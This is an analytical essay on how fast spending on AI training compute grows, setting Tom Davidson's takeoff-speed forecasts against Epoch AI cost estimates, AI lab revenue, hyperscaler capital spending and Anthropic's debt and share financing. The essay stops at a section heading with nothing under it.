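# How Fast Spending on AI Training Compute Grows as AI Becomes More Useful

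## Davidson's question and his 2023 forecast

Developers train an AI model by running a learning algorithm over a large body of data on thousands of specialised chips, often for months. The computation this takes is called training compute, and researchers count it in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. The largest training run by compute as of 2022 was probably the one for Google's language model PaLM, which used roughly 3 trillion trillion FLOP. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, so anyone forecasting AI progress has to guess how much money developers will spend on training compute.

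Tom Davidson made such a guess while working at Open Philanthropy, a philanthropic funder now called Coefficient Giving. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) asked how much time would pass between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks (weighted by their economic value in 2020) and AI that could readily automate all of them. He calls this interval takeoff, and its median length in his simulations is about three years. Spending on compute is one of several inputs to that estimate. He explains his spending numbers mostly in a much longer draft, the *Takeoff speeds report*.

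### Why spending enters the forecast

Davidson measures progress by the effective compute in the largest training run, which is a product of three things:

effective compute = software quality × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Software quality here means how much capability an algorithm gets from each FLOP. If one FLOP with 2025 algorithms does the work of ten with 2020 algorithms, software has improved tenfold. FLOP per dollar is hardware price-performance. The last term is the budget for the run, and a tenfold increase in it has the same effect as a tenfold improvement in chips or algorithms.

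Because the three terms multiply, their growth rates add if they are stated as continuous rates, which Davidson uses. A continuous rate g multiplies a quantity by e^g in a year, where e is about 2.718. Ordinary yearly percentages do not add. If spending and price-performance each grow by 50% in a year, their product grows by 125%. As continuous rates, the same growth is 40.5% plus 40.5%, which makes 81%, and e^0.81 is 2.25, the correct factor. The two conventions nearly agree at low rates, but the gap widens as rates rise. Davidson's headline rate for spending on the largest run is 97%, which multiplies spending by about 2.6 each year, whereas an ordinary 97% increase would slightly less than double it.

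He also counts in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. Dividing a continuous rate by 2.3, the natural logarithm of ten, converts it to OOMs per year.

### Wake-up

The 97% applies to the period after what Davidson calls "wake-up", not to 2023. Wake-up is the point at which governments, militaries and the heads of large technology companies realize how valuable AI could be and raise spending as fast as they can.

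He expected such a point because the market for AI chips was far smaller than the output AI could add. In the *Takeoff speeds report* he put gross world product (GWP), the world economy's total yearly output, at about $85 trillion, and he believed that AI well short of full human ability could add tens of trillions a year to it. He put the market for AI chips at about $20 billion a year and the revenue of the entire semiconductor industry at $550 billion. He granted that investors and governments already knew AI mattered, but thought their actions implied that they greatly underestimated it. He thought they would correct this by the time AI was producing trillions of dollars of output, and that impressive demonstrations would probably lead them to do so much earlier.

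The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the mathematical account of Davidson's simulation, treats wake-up as the moment people start raising their investments in AI. In the simulation, this happens when AI can readily automate a certain share of cognitive tasks, and Davidson's best guess for that share is 6%. A footnote in the summary as Open Philanthropy first hosted it gives 3%, but the main text gives 6% and labels it the current best guess, so 6% is the better figure to attribute to him.

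Davidson estimates that about half of world output, then near $100 trillion a year, goes to human labour, so automating 1% of tasks would be worth about $500 billion a year, and automating 6% about $3 trillion. But the 6% threshold is based on capability, not revenue. AI can "readily" automate a task if firms would find it profitable to adapt their work to the AI and could do so within a year if they made it a priority, even if they have not done so yet. AI could therefore pass the threshold while the industry's sales were still far below $3 trillion, and nobody could tell from company accounts when it had happened.

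In the model, investment grows at one set of rates before wake-up and a faster set after it. Davidson assumes both sets instead of deriving them from expected profit. He also forecasts spending for the period before wake-up. The draft's median guess for the most expensive training run of 2030 is about $4 billion, some 400 times the estimated $10 million for PaLM, and it does not depend on a general rush of investment.

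### How fast the world can add chips

To forecast the budget of the largest run after wake-up, Davidson splits it in two:

dollars on the largest run = world spending on compute × share of world compute that the run uses

This split leaves out a developer's own compute budget. It goes directly from the whole world to a single training run, although a developer also needs chips for experiments and for serving customers.

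For the first term, Davidson assumes that after wake-up, buyers will pay for as many chips as the industry can make. The term then depends on how fast the industry can expand when it is trying as hard as it can. He found no direct evidence on this, so he turned to analogies.

| Analogy | Continuous growth rate | What Davidson takes from it | His main reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semiconductor industry revenue | 6% (2012–20), 18% (2018–20) | 5–20% | Demand after wake-up will be much higher |
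| Revenue of TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer | 14% (2011–21), 29% (2019–21) | 15–30% | One firm can win customers and staff from rivals |
| Munitions output in the Second World War | Mostly 20–45% | 20–30% | Chip supply chains are far more complex |
| Time to build a chip factory (2–5 years) | 14–35%, if the number of factories doubles in that time | 10–25% | The doubling assumption "feels aggressive" |

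His central estimate, 22%, is the average of the midpoints of the last three ranges in the third column (22.5%, 25% and 17.5%). He leaves out the industry's revenue growth because he finds it the least informative of the four. A rate below 10% would surprise him because it seems very low for a world doing its best to make more chips. A rate above 40% would also surprise him, since production would then double in under 21 months.

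The wartime case is the closest parallel, because the industry faced sudden and nearly unlimited demand, but Davidson discounts it more than the others. American munitions output grew at up to 80% a year, though from a small base. Much of the wartime growth came from refitting existing factories, which will not work for the most advanced chips. TSMC's capital spending was growing at 35% a year while its workforce grew at only 8%, and Davidson doubts that a company could raise output by 30% a year for long without hiring faster.

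Davidson also considered the market for AI chips, which was already growing at about 30% a year. He excluded this figure from his estimate of total production because he thought the growth came from displacing other kinds of chips and not from new capacity. That is a reasonable ground for excluding it, and it means that sales of AI chips can grow faster than 22% a year for years without contradicting him, so long as factories are switching over from other products. The draft counts the difficulty of switching as part of the second term, the share, which rather blurs the distinction between the two terms.

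By "$ on FLOP globally", Davidson means something like the number of chips in the world, and by FLOP per dollar he means FLOP per chip. He knows that a rush of demand would push up the price of a chip of a given quality, but he deliberately leaves this out. Paying twice as much for the same chip doubles spending without adding compute, so actual dollar spending could grow much faster than 22% a year even if the quantity he is forecasting does not.

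Davidson's 22% is an estimate of growth in yearly chip production, which he uses as a stand-in for growth in the total stock of chips. Production and the stock grow at the same rate only if production has been growing steadily for a while. When production speeds up, the stock's growth rate takes time to catch up. The full simulation includes this delay, which makes takeoff slightly slower.

### How fast one run can claim a larger share

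The second term can change much faster, because putting existing chips to a different use doesn't require building a factory. Davidson imagines one large actor making a deal with TSMC or Nvidia for most of a year's output and using those chips to train a model with a hundred times the compute of any before it.

The draft starts from 2012 to 2018, when the compute used in the largest training runs rose about 300,000-fold, a continuous rate of 210% a year. Davidson subtracted 30 percentage points for better chips and another 30 for growth in the number of chips, which left 150% a year for the share, or a tenfold rise every 18 months. He did not expect that pace to return, because he thought the engineering problems of splitting one training run across ever more chips would be much harder than before. He settled on a tenfold rise roughly every two years, a rate of about 110% a year, and considered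 anything from 55% to 450% conceivable.

Yet the draft's totals use 75%, a tenfold rise every three years. In the published summary, Davidson has the share growing "by ~3X per year (growth rate of 72%)", but those rates differ. Tripling each year is a continuous rate of 110%, while a continuous rate of 72% is barely more than doubling. His results for the speed of takeoff fit the lower rate, so 75% is the figure to treat as his forecast. Adding 22% gives the 97% growth rate for spending on the largest run. Once the share reaches its maximum, that growth falls back to 22%.

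Davidson described the numbers in this part of the draft as "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data" and said that one significant figure would suit them better than two.

### The path in dollars

Put in ordinary terms, the rates come out as follows.

| Continuous rate | What it describes | Multiplies by, per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | World compute spending after wake-up | 1.25 | 3.2 years |
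| 75% | One run's share of world compute | 2.1 | 11 months |
| 97% | Spending on the largest run, at first | 2.6 | 9 months |
| 110% | The share, by the draft's own derivation | 3.0 | 8 months |

Suppose the largest run costs $1 billion at wake-up, and its share of world compute can rise tenfold. If the share grows at 75% a year, it reaches that limit in about three years. World spending on compute nearly doubles in that time, so the largest run then costs about $20 billion. After that, its cost grows only as fast as world spending, at 22% a year, and triples to about $59 billion over the next five years.

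Using a growth rate of 110% instead of 75% makes the jump in spending happen sooner but doesn't change its size. At 110%, the share reaches its limit after about two years, when the run costs roughly $16 billion, but by year eight the run costs $59 billion at either rate. The size of the jump depends on how much room there is to grow, and the draft allows anything from a tenfold to a ten-thousandfold rise, with the lower end more likely.

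Davidson was revising an earlier forecast from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors, usually called Bio Anchors. The report used comparisons with brains and evolution to estimate how much compute is needed to train an AI that transforms the economy, and when someone could afford it. Cotra's best guess was that spending on the largest training run would grow 28% a year, doubling every two and a half years, until one run cost 1% of US GDP, and then 3% a year, about as fast as the economy.

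From the same $1 billion, Cotra's path reaches between $9 billion and $10 billion after eight years, about a sixth of Davidson's figure, even though her growth rate is higher for most of the period (28% against 22%). The difference comes from the early jump in the share, which her path lacks, and later from her slowdown, which Davidson places at $200 billion. Her run reaches that level after about 19 years. By then his would cost around $640 billion and still be doubling about every three years, up to a cap tied to world output.

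### What spending adds to takeoff speed

Davidson estimates how long takeoff will last by dividing a distance by a speed. The distance is the increase in effective compute needed to go from training AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks to training AI that can do all of them. His best guess is 4 OOMs, and he considers anything from 1 to 8 plausible. The speed is the sum of the three growth rates.

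After wake-up he expects software to improve at about 31% a year and FLOP per dollar to start out doubling every three years, which is about 23%. With 97% for spending, the total is 151%, or roughly 0.7 OOMs of effective compute a year. Spending supplies about 0.4 of that, more than hardware and software together. Once the share stops rising, spending contributes only about 0.1 OOMs a year and the published total drops to 0.4. (The three starting rates would give nearer 0.3. Presumably the rest is hardware progress, which he expects to speed up as research budgets grow.)

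For a gap of 4 OOMs, Davidson assumes that the rising share covers one and that the other three are covered at 0.4 OOMs a year, which takes about eight years without help from AI. The Full Takeoff Model first lengthens this to twelve years by adding bottlenecks, then shortens it to five by including AI's contributions to research and economic output. Some of the extra output is spent on training. If automation raises GDP growth from 3% to 7% a year, spending on the largest run grows 4 percentage points faster. The median of three years comes from running the model 10,000 times with varied inputs. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* lets readers run it with their own parameters.

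The spending forecast doesn't greatly affect the date at which AI can do everything, but it can matter far more for the speed of takeoff. Davidson attributes about two years of the difference between his timeline and Cotra's to faster growth in the fraction of world output spent on one training run, and about six years to the help that earlier AI systems give. If the gap is only 2 OOMs, a rising share of output covers half of it, and the crossing takes two to three years even without automation. The simulated takeoffs of under a year come mostly from cases where the gap is small and the share can still rise a lot, along with some where AI has already taken over much of AI research.

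Developers who scale up their training runs early, while AI is still of limited use, leave less room for a sudden jump later, an implication Davidson calls counterintuitive. He stopped short of recommending early scaling, partly because a burst of larger runs might itself set off the wake-up and leave less time to prepare.

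## Evidence from estimates of what training runs cost

Davidson's 97% figure is for the largest single training run, so the most direct way to check it is to look at what such runs have cost. Developers seldom disclose these costs, and most of the usable figures come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps a database of more than 3,200 machine-learning systems and the compute used to train them.

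### How to price an undisclosed run

Epoch's researchers first work out how many chip-hours a run took. If the developer has published the number of chips and the length of the run, they multiply the two. Otherwise, they divide the model's training compute by the speed each chip would have reached in practice, which is well below the advertised maximum. For the most secretive developers, the compute figure is itself an estimate.

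Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, turn chip-hours into dollars in three ways. Their preferred method charges a run for the value its hardware loses during training, plus electricity. The developer can use the chips again afterwards, but they are worth less because better ones have come out. Cottier and colleagues assume that value falls by 0.14 OOMs a year (about 28%), the pace at which the performance per dollar of AI chips had been improving. For the hardware, this gives

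amortized cost ≈ value per chip when training starts × chip-years used × 0.32

where 0.32 is the same 0.14 OOMs written as a continuous rate.

BLOOM, for example, is an open language model that a large research collaboration trained in 2022. Its final run took 1,161,261 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s, or about 133 chip-years. An A100 cost $15,000 in 2020. Multiplying by 1.66 for the rest of the server and by 1.23 for the network between servers gives about $30,600 per installed chip. By the time training began in spring 2022, that hardware would have lost about 40% of its value, leaving $18,400. Charging 32% of that value per chip-year for 133 chip-years gives roughly $0.8 million, and electricity adds a little more.

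The second method multiplies chip-hours by the hourly price cloud companies charge. It is simpler, but its estimates are about twice as high on average ($2 million for BLOOM). Cottier and colleagues think it overstates the cost for developers that own their chips or negotiate private deals.

The third method estimates the full cost of developing a model. It multiplies the compute by a factor with a median of 2.2 to allow for experiments, failed attempts and fine-tuning, then adds the pay of researchers and engineers. Because the method requires a list of each model's contributors, Cottier and colleagues applied it to only four models.

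Cottier and colleagues could check their estimates against real costs in only two cases. Judging from BLOOM's budget and energy records, its final training run cost about $1.2 million, which is between the amortized and cloud estimates. For OPT-175B, a language model from Meta, the training log implies a cost of $1.98 million, compared with an amortized estimate of $0.7 million and a cloud estimate of $1.5 million. The amortized method, which they prefer, was therefore too low both times. They say such estimates are generally accurate to within a factor of three or four, or five for models that Google trained on its own chips (TPUs). The growth rate is more reliable than any single cost estimate, since an error that affects every model equally doesn't change the trend.

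### The trend to 2023 and the billion-dollar forecast

The latest version of the paper covers 41 models released between late 2015 and the end of 2023, each among the ten most compute-intensive at its release. Their amortized cost grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the first version, which used up to 45 models and found the same central rate. Estimating costs from cloud prices gives a growth factor of 2.5 a year. Leaving out the models Google trained on TPUs, which have no market price because Google has never sold them, raises the figure to about 3.

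The two most expensive training runs in the sample were OpenAI's GPT-4, at $40 million, and Google's Gemini Ultra, at $30 million. These are amortized costs. Buying the hardware for GPT-4 would have cost about $800 million.

Cottier and colleagues estimate that the amortized hardware cost of developing GPT-4, including experiments, was $90 million. Across the four models they examined this way, hardware made up 47–64% of the total cost, staff 29–49% and energy 2–6%, so developing GPT-4 probably cost between $140 million and $190 million. Gemini Ultra had the highest staff share, 49%, partly because TPUs are cheap for Google and partly because the Gemini paper lists 941 contributors, many of whom may have done very little, compared with 284 for GPT-4.

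The paper extrapolated from GPT-4's cost, multiplying it by 2.4 each year, and forecast that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion to train by the start of 2027. That date is now a few weeks away, and Epoch has not published an estimate that high. The highest estimate in the table accompanying *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months* (Cottier and Rahman, 2024) is $500 million, for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. The trend from GPT-4 would have reached only about $300 million by that month.

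Epoch AI derived the Grok 4 figure from an estimated 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chip. Both renting the chips at about $2 an hour and the depreciation method give a cost of $490 million. Both calculations use the same estimate of chip-hours, so their agreement doesn't show that the estimate is right. Epoch estimated the chip-hours from what was known about the previous model, Grok 3, and assumptions about how far xAI had scaled up from it. Much of this rests on xAI's public statements, which are often vague.

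The table contains nothing newer than Grok 4. Dror Poleg's *The price of the frontier* tracks the record training cost in Epoch's database through July 2026, when it was still only about ten times GPT-4's. Missing data is a much more likely explanation than costs having stopped rising in 2025. If the record had kept growing 2.4 times a year, it would have passed $1 billion in the spring of 2026. Developers can certainly afford such a run. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026. At that pace, $1 billion is about 2.5% of a year's spending. Jeetu Patel, the president of the networking company Cisco, puts the cost of training a frontier model at $3 billion to $5 billion, according to *一个闭源AI模型烧掉50亿美元，可能几个月后就过时* on the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻, but the figure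 comes with no method. The forecast has probably come true, though no published estimate of a particular run confirms it.

### The late-2026 growth rates

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on November 5, 2026, gives a faster growth rate for training costs, a factor of 3.5 per year. It also reports that the training compute of frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 per year since 2020, and that AI chip performance per dollar has grown by a factor of 1.49 per year since 2023.

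Compute is dollars multiplied by compute per dollar, so these figures can be checked against each other. Multiplying 3.5 by 1.49 gives about 5.2, which is within the range of 4 to 6 that Epoch AI gives for compute. This is only rough support for the 3.5, because the compute and price-performance figures cover different periods and the dashboard does not state which models or years the cost figure covers.

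The two growth rates, 3.5 and 2.4 times a year, most likely differ because they cover different periods and models. The older rate is a line through the ten largest models of any kind since 2016, and the early ones include systems for playing games and recognizing images. The compute trend follows the top five language models since 2020, and the newer cost trend presumably follows much the same group because it fits the compute trend so well. Language models started from a lower cost. In Epoch AI's cost table, the most expensive run of 2019 was OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2 and cost $4 million. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released about five months later, cost $2 million. Costs grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from OpenAI Five to Grok 4, and by a factor of 2.9 a year from GPT-3 to Grok 4.

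The record also moves in jumps. It rose from $4 million in December 2019 to only $5 million in November 2022, when GPT-3.5 came out, and then GPT-4 raised it eightfold within four months. With so few record-setting runs, a difference between 2.4 and 3.5 is weak evidence that growth has accelerated.

### Davidson's rate and his guess for 2030

Davidson's post-wake-up growth rate of 97% multiplies spending by 2.6 a year. That is within the interval around the 2.4 estimate and well below the 3.5 estimate, so costs were already growing about as fast as he expected them to grow after wake-up, or faster.

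The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* estimate that spending on the largest training runs grew by about 0.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year, or 3.2-fold, over the previous decade. They project slower growth during takeoff, about 0.3 OOMs a year. Wake-up would speed up spending growth, but limits on budgets and the world's chip supply would slow it down.

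| Growth in spending on large runs | Times per year | OOMs per year | Continuous rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's guess for 2022–2030 | 2.1 | 0.33 | 75% |
| Cottier and colleagues, 2016–2023 | 2.4 | 0.38 | 88% |
| Davidson's forecast after wake-up | 2.6 | 0.42 | 97% |
| Davidson's slides, previous decade | 3.2 | 0.5 | 115% |
| Epoch AI, late 2026 | 3.5 | 0.54 | 125% |

So nobody can tell from the growth in training costs whether wake-up has happened. Costs were already rising this fast when the largest runs cost a few million dollars and few people outside the field had heard of them. Davidson's forecast of a later slowdown to 22% a year is harder to judge. The cost estimates so far show no slowdown, but they stop at $500 million.

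Davidson left rising chip prices out of his forecast, so fast growth in spending would be weak evidence about it if chips had become more expensive. That doesn't appear to have happened over the period since 2023 as a whole. According to Epoch AI, price-performance barely changed until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. On average it grew 1.49 times a year, doubling every 1.7 years, whereas Davidson expected it to double every three years at first.

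His guess for 2030 now looks too low. For the cost of the largest run to go from about $10 million in 2022 to $4 billion in 2030, it would have to grow by a factor of 2.1 a year, reaching roughly $100 million in mid-2025. Grok 4, released around then, cost about five times that. Starting from $500 million, the cost would reach $4 billion by 2030 if it grew by a factor of only 1.5 a year. It would get there by late 2027 at a factor of 2.4, and by early 2027 at 3.5.

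If anything, this comparison understates how much faster spending grew than Davidson guessed. His $10 million figure was for PaLM, which Epoch AI's table lists at $3 million. By Epoch's estimates, the cost of the largest runs rose about 170-fold in a little over three years, while Davidson expected a 400-fold rise in eight.

### What the final run leaves out

All these trends cover only the final training run, which produces the released model. They omit the smaller runs that test ideas beforehand, failed runs, the generation of synthetic training data, and models that are never released.

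Together these cost far more than the final runs. Epoch AI estimates, from press reports of documents OpenAI had shown investors, that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. Only about $500 million of that went to final runs, mostly for GPT-4.5. Epoch estimated the cost of that run by assuming 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Values near the middle of those ranges give around $400 million. The extremes give $130 million and $1.2 billion, so the cost of even a well-studied run can be very hard to estimate.

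In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) tested whether OpenAI was unusual by comparing it with MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that published their compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Final runs took 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax, 12.3% at Z.ai and 9.6% at OpenAI. Total R&D compute spending was therefore about four to ten times the spending on final runs, whereas Cottier and colleagues had assumed a factor of about two. Denain and Wu count all of a company's R&D compute spending, while the earlier multiplier covers the development of one model. But multiplying the cost of a final run by 2.2 will probably give far too low an estimate of a company's total R&D compute spending.

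These companies also spend more on research than on inference, the computation used to run models for customers. The figures below are from Epoch AI, except OpenAI's, which come from the 2024 estimate above.

| Company and period | R&D compute | Inference compute | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 2.8 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 1.5 |
| MiniMax, first three quarters of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 3.7 |
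| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 20 |

The two Chinese companies' figures are the most reliable because they come from the companies' listing documents. Epoch calls its estimates for Anthropic "somewhat speculative" because they rest on press reports. It calculated Anthropic's inference figure from a reported profit margin. OpenAI's inference figure presumably excludes what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in Microsoft products.

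The cost of final training runs can move separately from total research spending because the runs are such a small part of it. Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, in a year when its R&D compute spending was projected to rise from about $5 billion to $9 billion. Someone who tracked only the cost of its flagship runs would have thought OpenAI was cutting back. Conversely, a company that puts a tenth of its research compute into final runs could triple the next run's budget by running fewer experiments, without raising new money.

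To tell these cases apart, outsiders would need to know how developers divide their compute. Anthropic has begun to publish some information of this kind in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which includes a measure of how the company allocates compute. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor this measure.

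## Evidence from company revenue, budgets and borrowing

Davidson's model does not include a profit motive, which he called a significant weakness when answering a reader's questions about the 2023 report. He said his assumption that investment grows faster after wake-up could fail if AI firms capture so little of the value they create that they can't raise money for training runs much above $5 billion, even after many actors have woken up.

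### Revenue

*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) adds together the annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, which cancels out whatever Anthropic gained by taking customers from OpenAI.

| Date | Combined annualized revenue | Growth since the previous date, as a yearly factor |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | $2.1 billion | |
| Start of 2025 | $6.5 billion | 3.1 |
| Start of 2026 | $30 billion | 4.7 |
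| August 2026 | $105 billion | 7.5 |

Companies normally grow more slowly as they get bigger, but these two sped up. You and Bye suggest that coding agents became good enough for much wider use around the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. If so, the faster growth may be temporary. ChatGPT and GPT-4 increased OpenAI's revenue more than tenfold in 2023, but it only tripled in 2024. Growth may also have slowed during 2026. Combined revenue nearly doubled in the first three months, to about $55 billion, then took around four months to double again, although the reported dates and amounts are too uncertain for this to be strong evidence.

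The total also mixes two accounting methods. When a customer buys access to a model through a cloud platform, Anthropic books the full price, while OpenAI books only what the cloud company passes on. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, OpenAI used to receive 20% of the revenue from its models that Microsoft hosted, and since April 2026 it has received none. According to *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Axios, October 2026), a widely reported figure of $70 billion for OpenAI had counted partners' sales in full, as Anthropic does, and OpenAI's usual method gave about $50 billion.

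OpenAI's revenue then seems to have stalled. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (Fortune, December 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. OpenAI says it is "rapidly growing". Two flat months at one company don't show that the market has slowed, particularly when its main rival may be taking the customers, but they make it unsafe to assume the 7.5-fold rate will continue into 2027.

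### Compute budgets

Anthropic's spending on compute is roughly quadrupling every year and OpenAI's is roughly tripling, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Anthropic spent $433 million in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

Anthropic's revenue has recently grown even faster than that. In December 2025, according to press reports cited by Epoch AI, the company optimistically projected $4.5 billion of revenue for the year. Its compute cost about $6.8 billion that year, or $1.50 for every dollar of revenue. By the third quarter of 2026, it was spending on compute at a rate of close to $40 billion a year, and its annualized revenue had reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July, which works out to about 60 cents of compute per dollar of revenue. Anthropic's accounting makes the second ratio look lower than it should, but probably not by enough to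 reverse the change.

One reason Anthropic didn't spend more is that compute was scarce. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that even record capital spending wasn't buying enough to meet demand. Caution also played a part, because a lab that signs long contracts still has to pay if the customers it expected never arrive. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, complained in December 2025 of rivals who "pull the risk dial too far", and said in February that Anthropic was spending somewhat less than some others. The newsletter writer taekim argues in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that Anthropic underestimated demand and will probably suffer for it. Anthropic still made very large commitments, which The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* puts at about 13 years of spending at the third-quarter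 pace.

Anthropic now spends Davidson's $5 billion on compute about every six or seven weeks, but this doesn't show that any single run has cost that much. If research took 60% of Anthropic's compute, as in 2025, and final runs took 10% to 23% of that share, as at the three companies Denain and Wu compared, Anthropic would spend roughly $2 billion to $5 billion a year on all its final runs combined. A run well above $5 billion would therefore require a change in priorities or another year or so of growth, but not a new way of earning money from AI.

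### Capital spending by the hyperscalers

Hyperscaler capex covers much more than a lab's budget does. It pays for data centers that serve many customers, and Epoch AI concludes that most of the world's AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI. Some of the spending has little to do with AI. Amazon's total, for example, includes robots and satellites (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*).

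*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) gives the best recent totals for capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. The four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. That was also 84% of their spending in all of 2024, which puts the 2024 total at about $250 billion. For 2025, *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026* (IEEE ComSoc, 2025) implies about $440 billion, but that includes Oracle. The 2023 figure below is only an extrapolation back from 2024, using the 70% yearly growth that Epoch AI has measured.

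| Year | Capex | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Roughly $150 billion | Four |
| 2024 | About $250 billion | Four |
| 2025 | About $440 billion | Four plus Oracle |
| 2026 | $720–740 billion (October guidance) | Four |

Forecasters kept underestimating AI capex. Wall Street's consensus forecast for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026).

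The third-quarter results give no spending totals for 2027, but Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects its capex to "increase significantly". Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably reach a trillion dollars. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that several banks also expect AI capex of $1 trillion in 2027. A rise from $730 billion to $1 trillion would be only 37%, about half the recent growth rate. But the 2026 forecasts turned out too low, and it would not be surprising if this one did too.

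### Spending overtakes cash flow

Until 2026, Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle could pay for their data centers out of the cash their businesses generated. In June, Epoch AI estimated when that would end by fitting exponential trends to the companies' combined filings from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. Capex was growing about 70% a year and operating cash flow about 23%, so capex would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

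The five companies' capital spending did exceed their operating cash over the first nine months of 2026, by $556.9 billion to $542.9 billion, according to Ehsan (2026), in *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In*. That had never happened in data going back to 2011. The timing also looks right, because the companies were probably still in surplus at midyear. Their shortfall for the nine months was $14 billion, while CFi.CN's *AI基建狂飙推高资本开支 自由现金流承压但收入增速亮眼* (2026) puts the shortfall of the four largest cloud companies at $25 billion for the third quarter alone.

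Epoch was less accurate about individual companies. Its trends implied that spending would exceed operating cash flow in early 2027 at Alphabet and in the third quarter of 2027 at Meta, but this happened at both companies in the third quarter of 2026. Microsoft's operating cash flow still exceeded its spending by $18.6 billion.

The companies have responded by keeping more cash and raising money from outside. Ehsan finds that they cut share buybacks by 83%, to $13.6 billion over the nine months. By June they had raised $255 billion in debt and new shares, more than twice the total for all of 2025, according to Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026).

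A company can spend more cash than it takes in and still report a profit, because it charges the cost of a data center against profit gradually over the center's life. Amazon (2026) reported a free cash outflow of $42.4 billion over twelve months, yet its operating income rose from $17.4 billion to $28.1 billion in the third quarter, and sales at its cloud division grew 39%. Meta is in a weaker position. Meta (2026) reported that revenue grew 26% in the quarter while costs grew 68%, which cut operating income by 37%. Amazon already has customers paying for its new capacity, while Meta relies much more on products that don't yet cover their costs.

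### Who lends to a frontier lab

Anthropic has a shorter record than any of these companies and no older business to borrow against, so its financing is a harder test of whether investors will pay for growth in compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes one deal in which investors committed $34.5 billion to buy more than a gigawatt of computing systems built on Google's TPUs. Funds managed by the investment firm Apollo led the lending, with Blackstone and several global banks.

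AI XPV Platform, a company created for the purpose, borrows this money instead of Anthropic. It buys the machines and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments cover the interest and gradually repay the debt. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as machines arrive, so the amount they are owed is never much more than the value of the equipment they could seize.

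The debt has three layers, called tranches. If money runs short, the holders of the first two get paid before the holders of the third.

| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, guarantees the A tranches. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the machines sold. It must then cover what the A lenders are still owed, up to a reported $29 billion. The B lenders depend on Anthropic's payments and on what the used machines sell for, which may not be much. Cottier and colleagues assumed that AI hardware loses 28% of its value each year, which would leave it worth about half its original price after two years.

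The 2.75 percentage point gap between A2 and B is the most the guarantee could be worth to lenders, because A2 also has the earlier claim on any money. On $24 billion, that is at most $660 million a year.

A further $15.2 billion of debt pays for five data centers to house Anthropic's machines. The cloud company Fluidstack rents the buildings and supplies the capacity to Anthropic, and Google covers part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack fails to pay. Epoch AI concludes from the two sets of loans that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth. I think that is right for the near term, but the deal is weaker evidence of lenders' confidence in Anthropic than its size suggests. Broadcom guarantees 87% of the chip debt. Lenders provided $4.5 billion without a guarantee, which is about half of Anthropic's annualized revenue at the end of 2025. Much larger deals of this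 kind will need suppliers willing to guarantee much larger sums, and a supplier that has guaranteed many customers' debts could face all the claims at once if demand for AI fell.

Anthropic's share sale had no such guarantee. The company went public on November 19, 2026, selling 980 million shares at $83 each, as the Associated Press (November 2026) reports in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. The roughly $81 billion from the base offering would pay for two years of compute at the third-quarter pace, if the company received all of it and spent it all that way. The first day's trading valued Anthropic at about $1.75 trillion, some 27 times its annualized revenue in July. The price fell below $83 within a week but was about 45% above $83 by December 4, so investors disagree about what the company will earn.

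### Which comes first, revenue or spending

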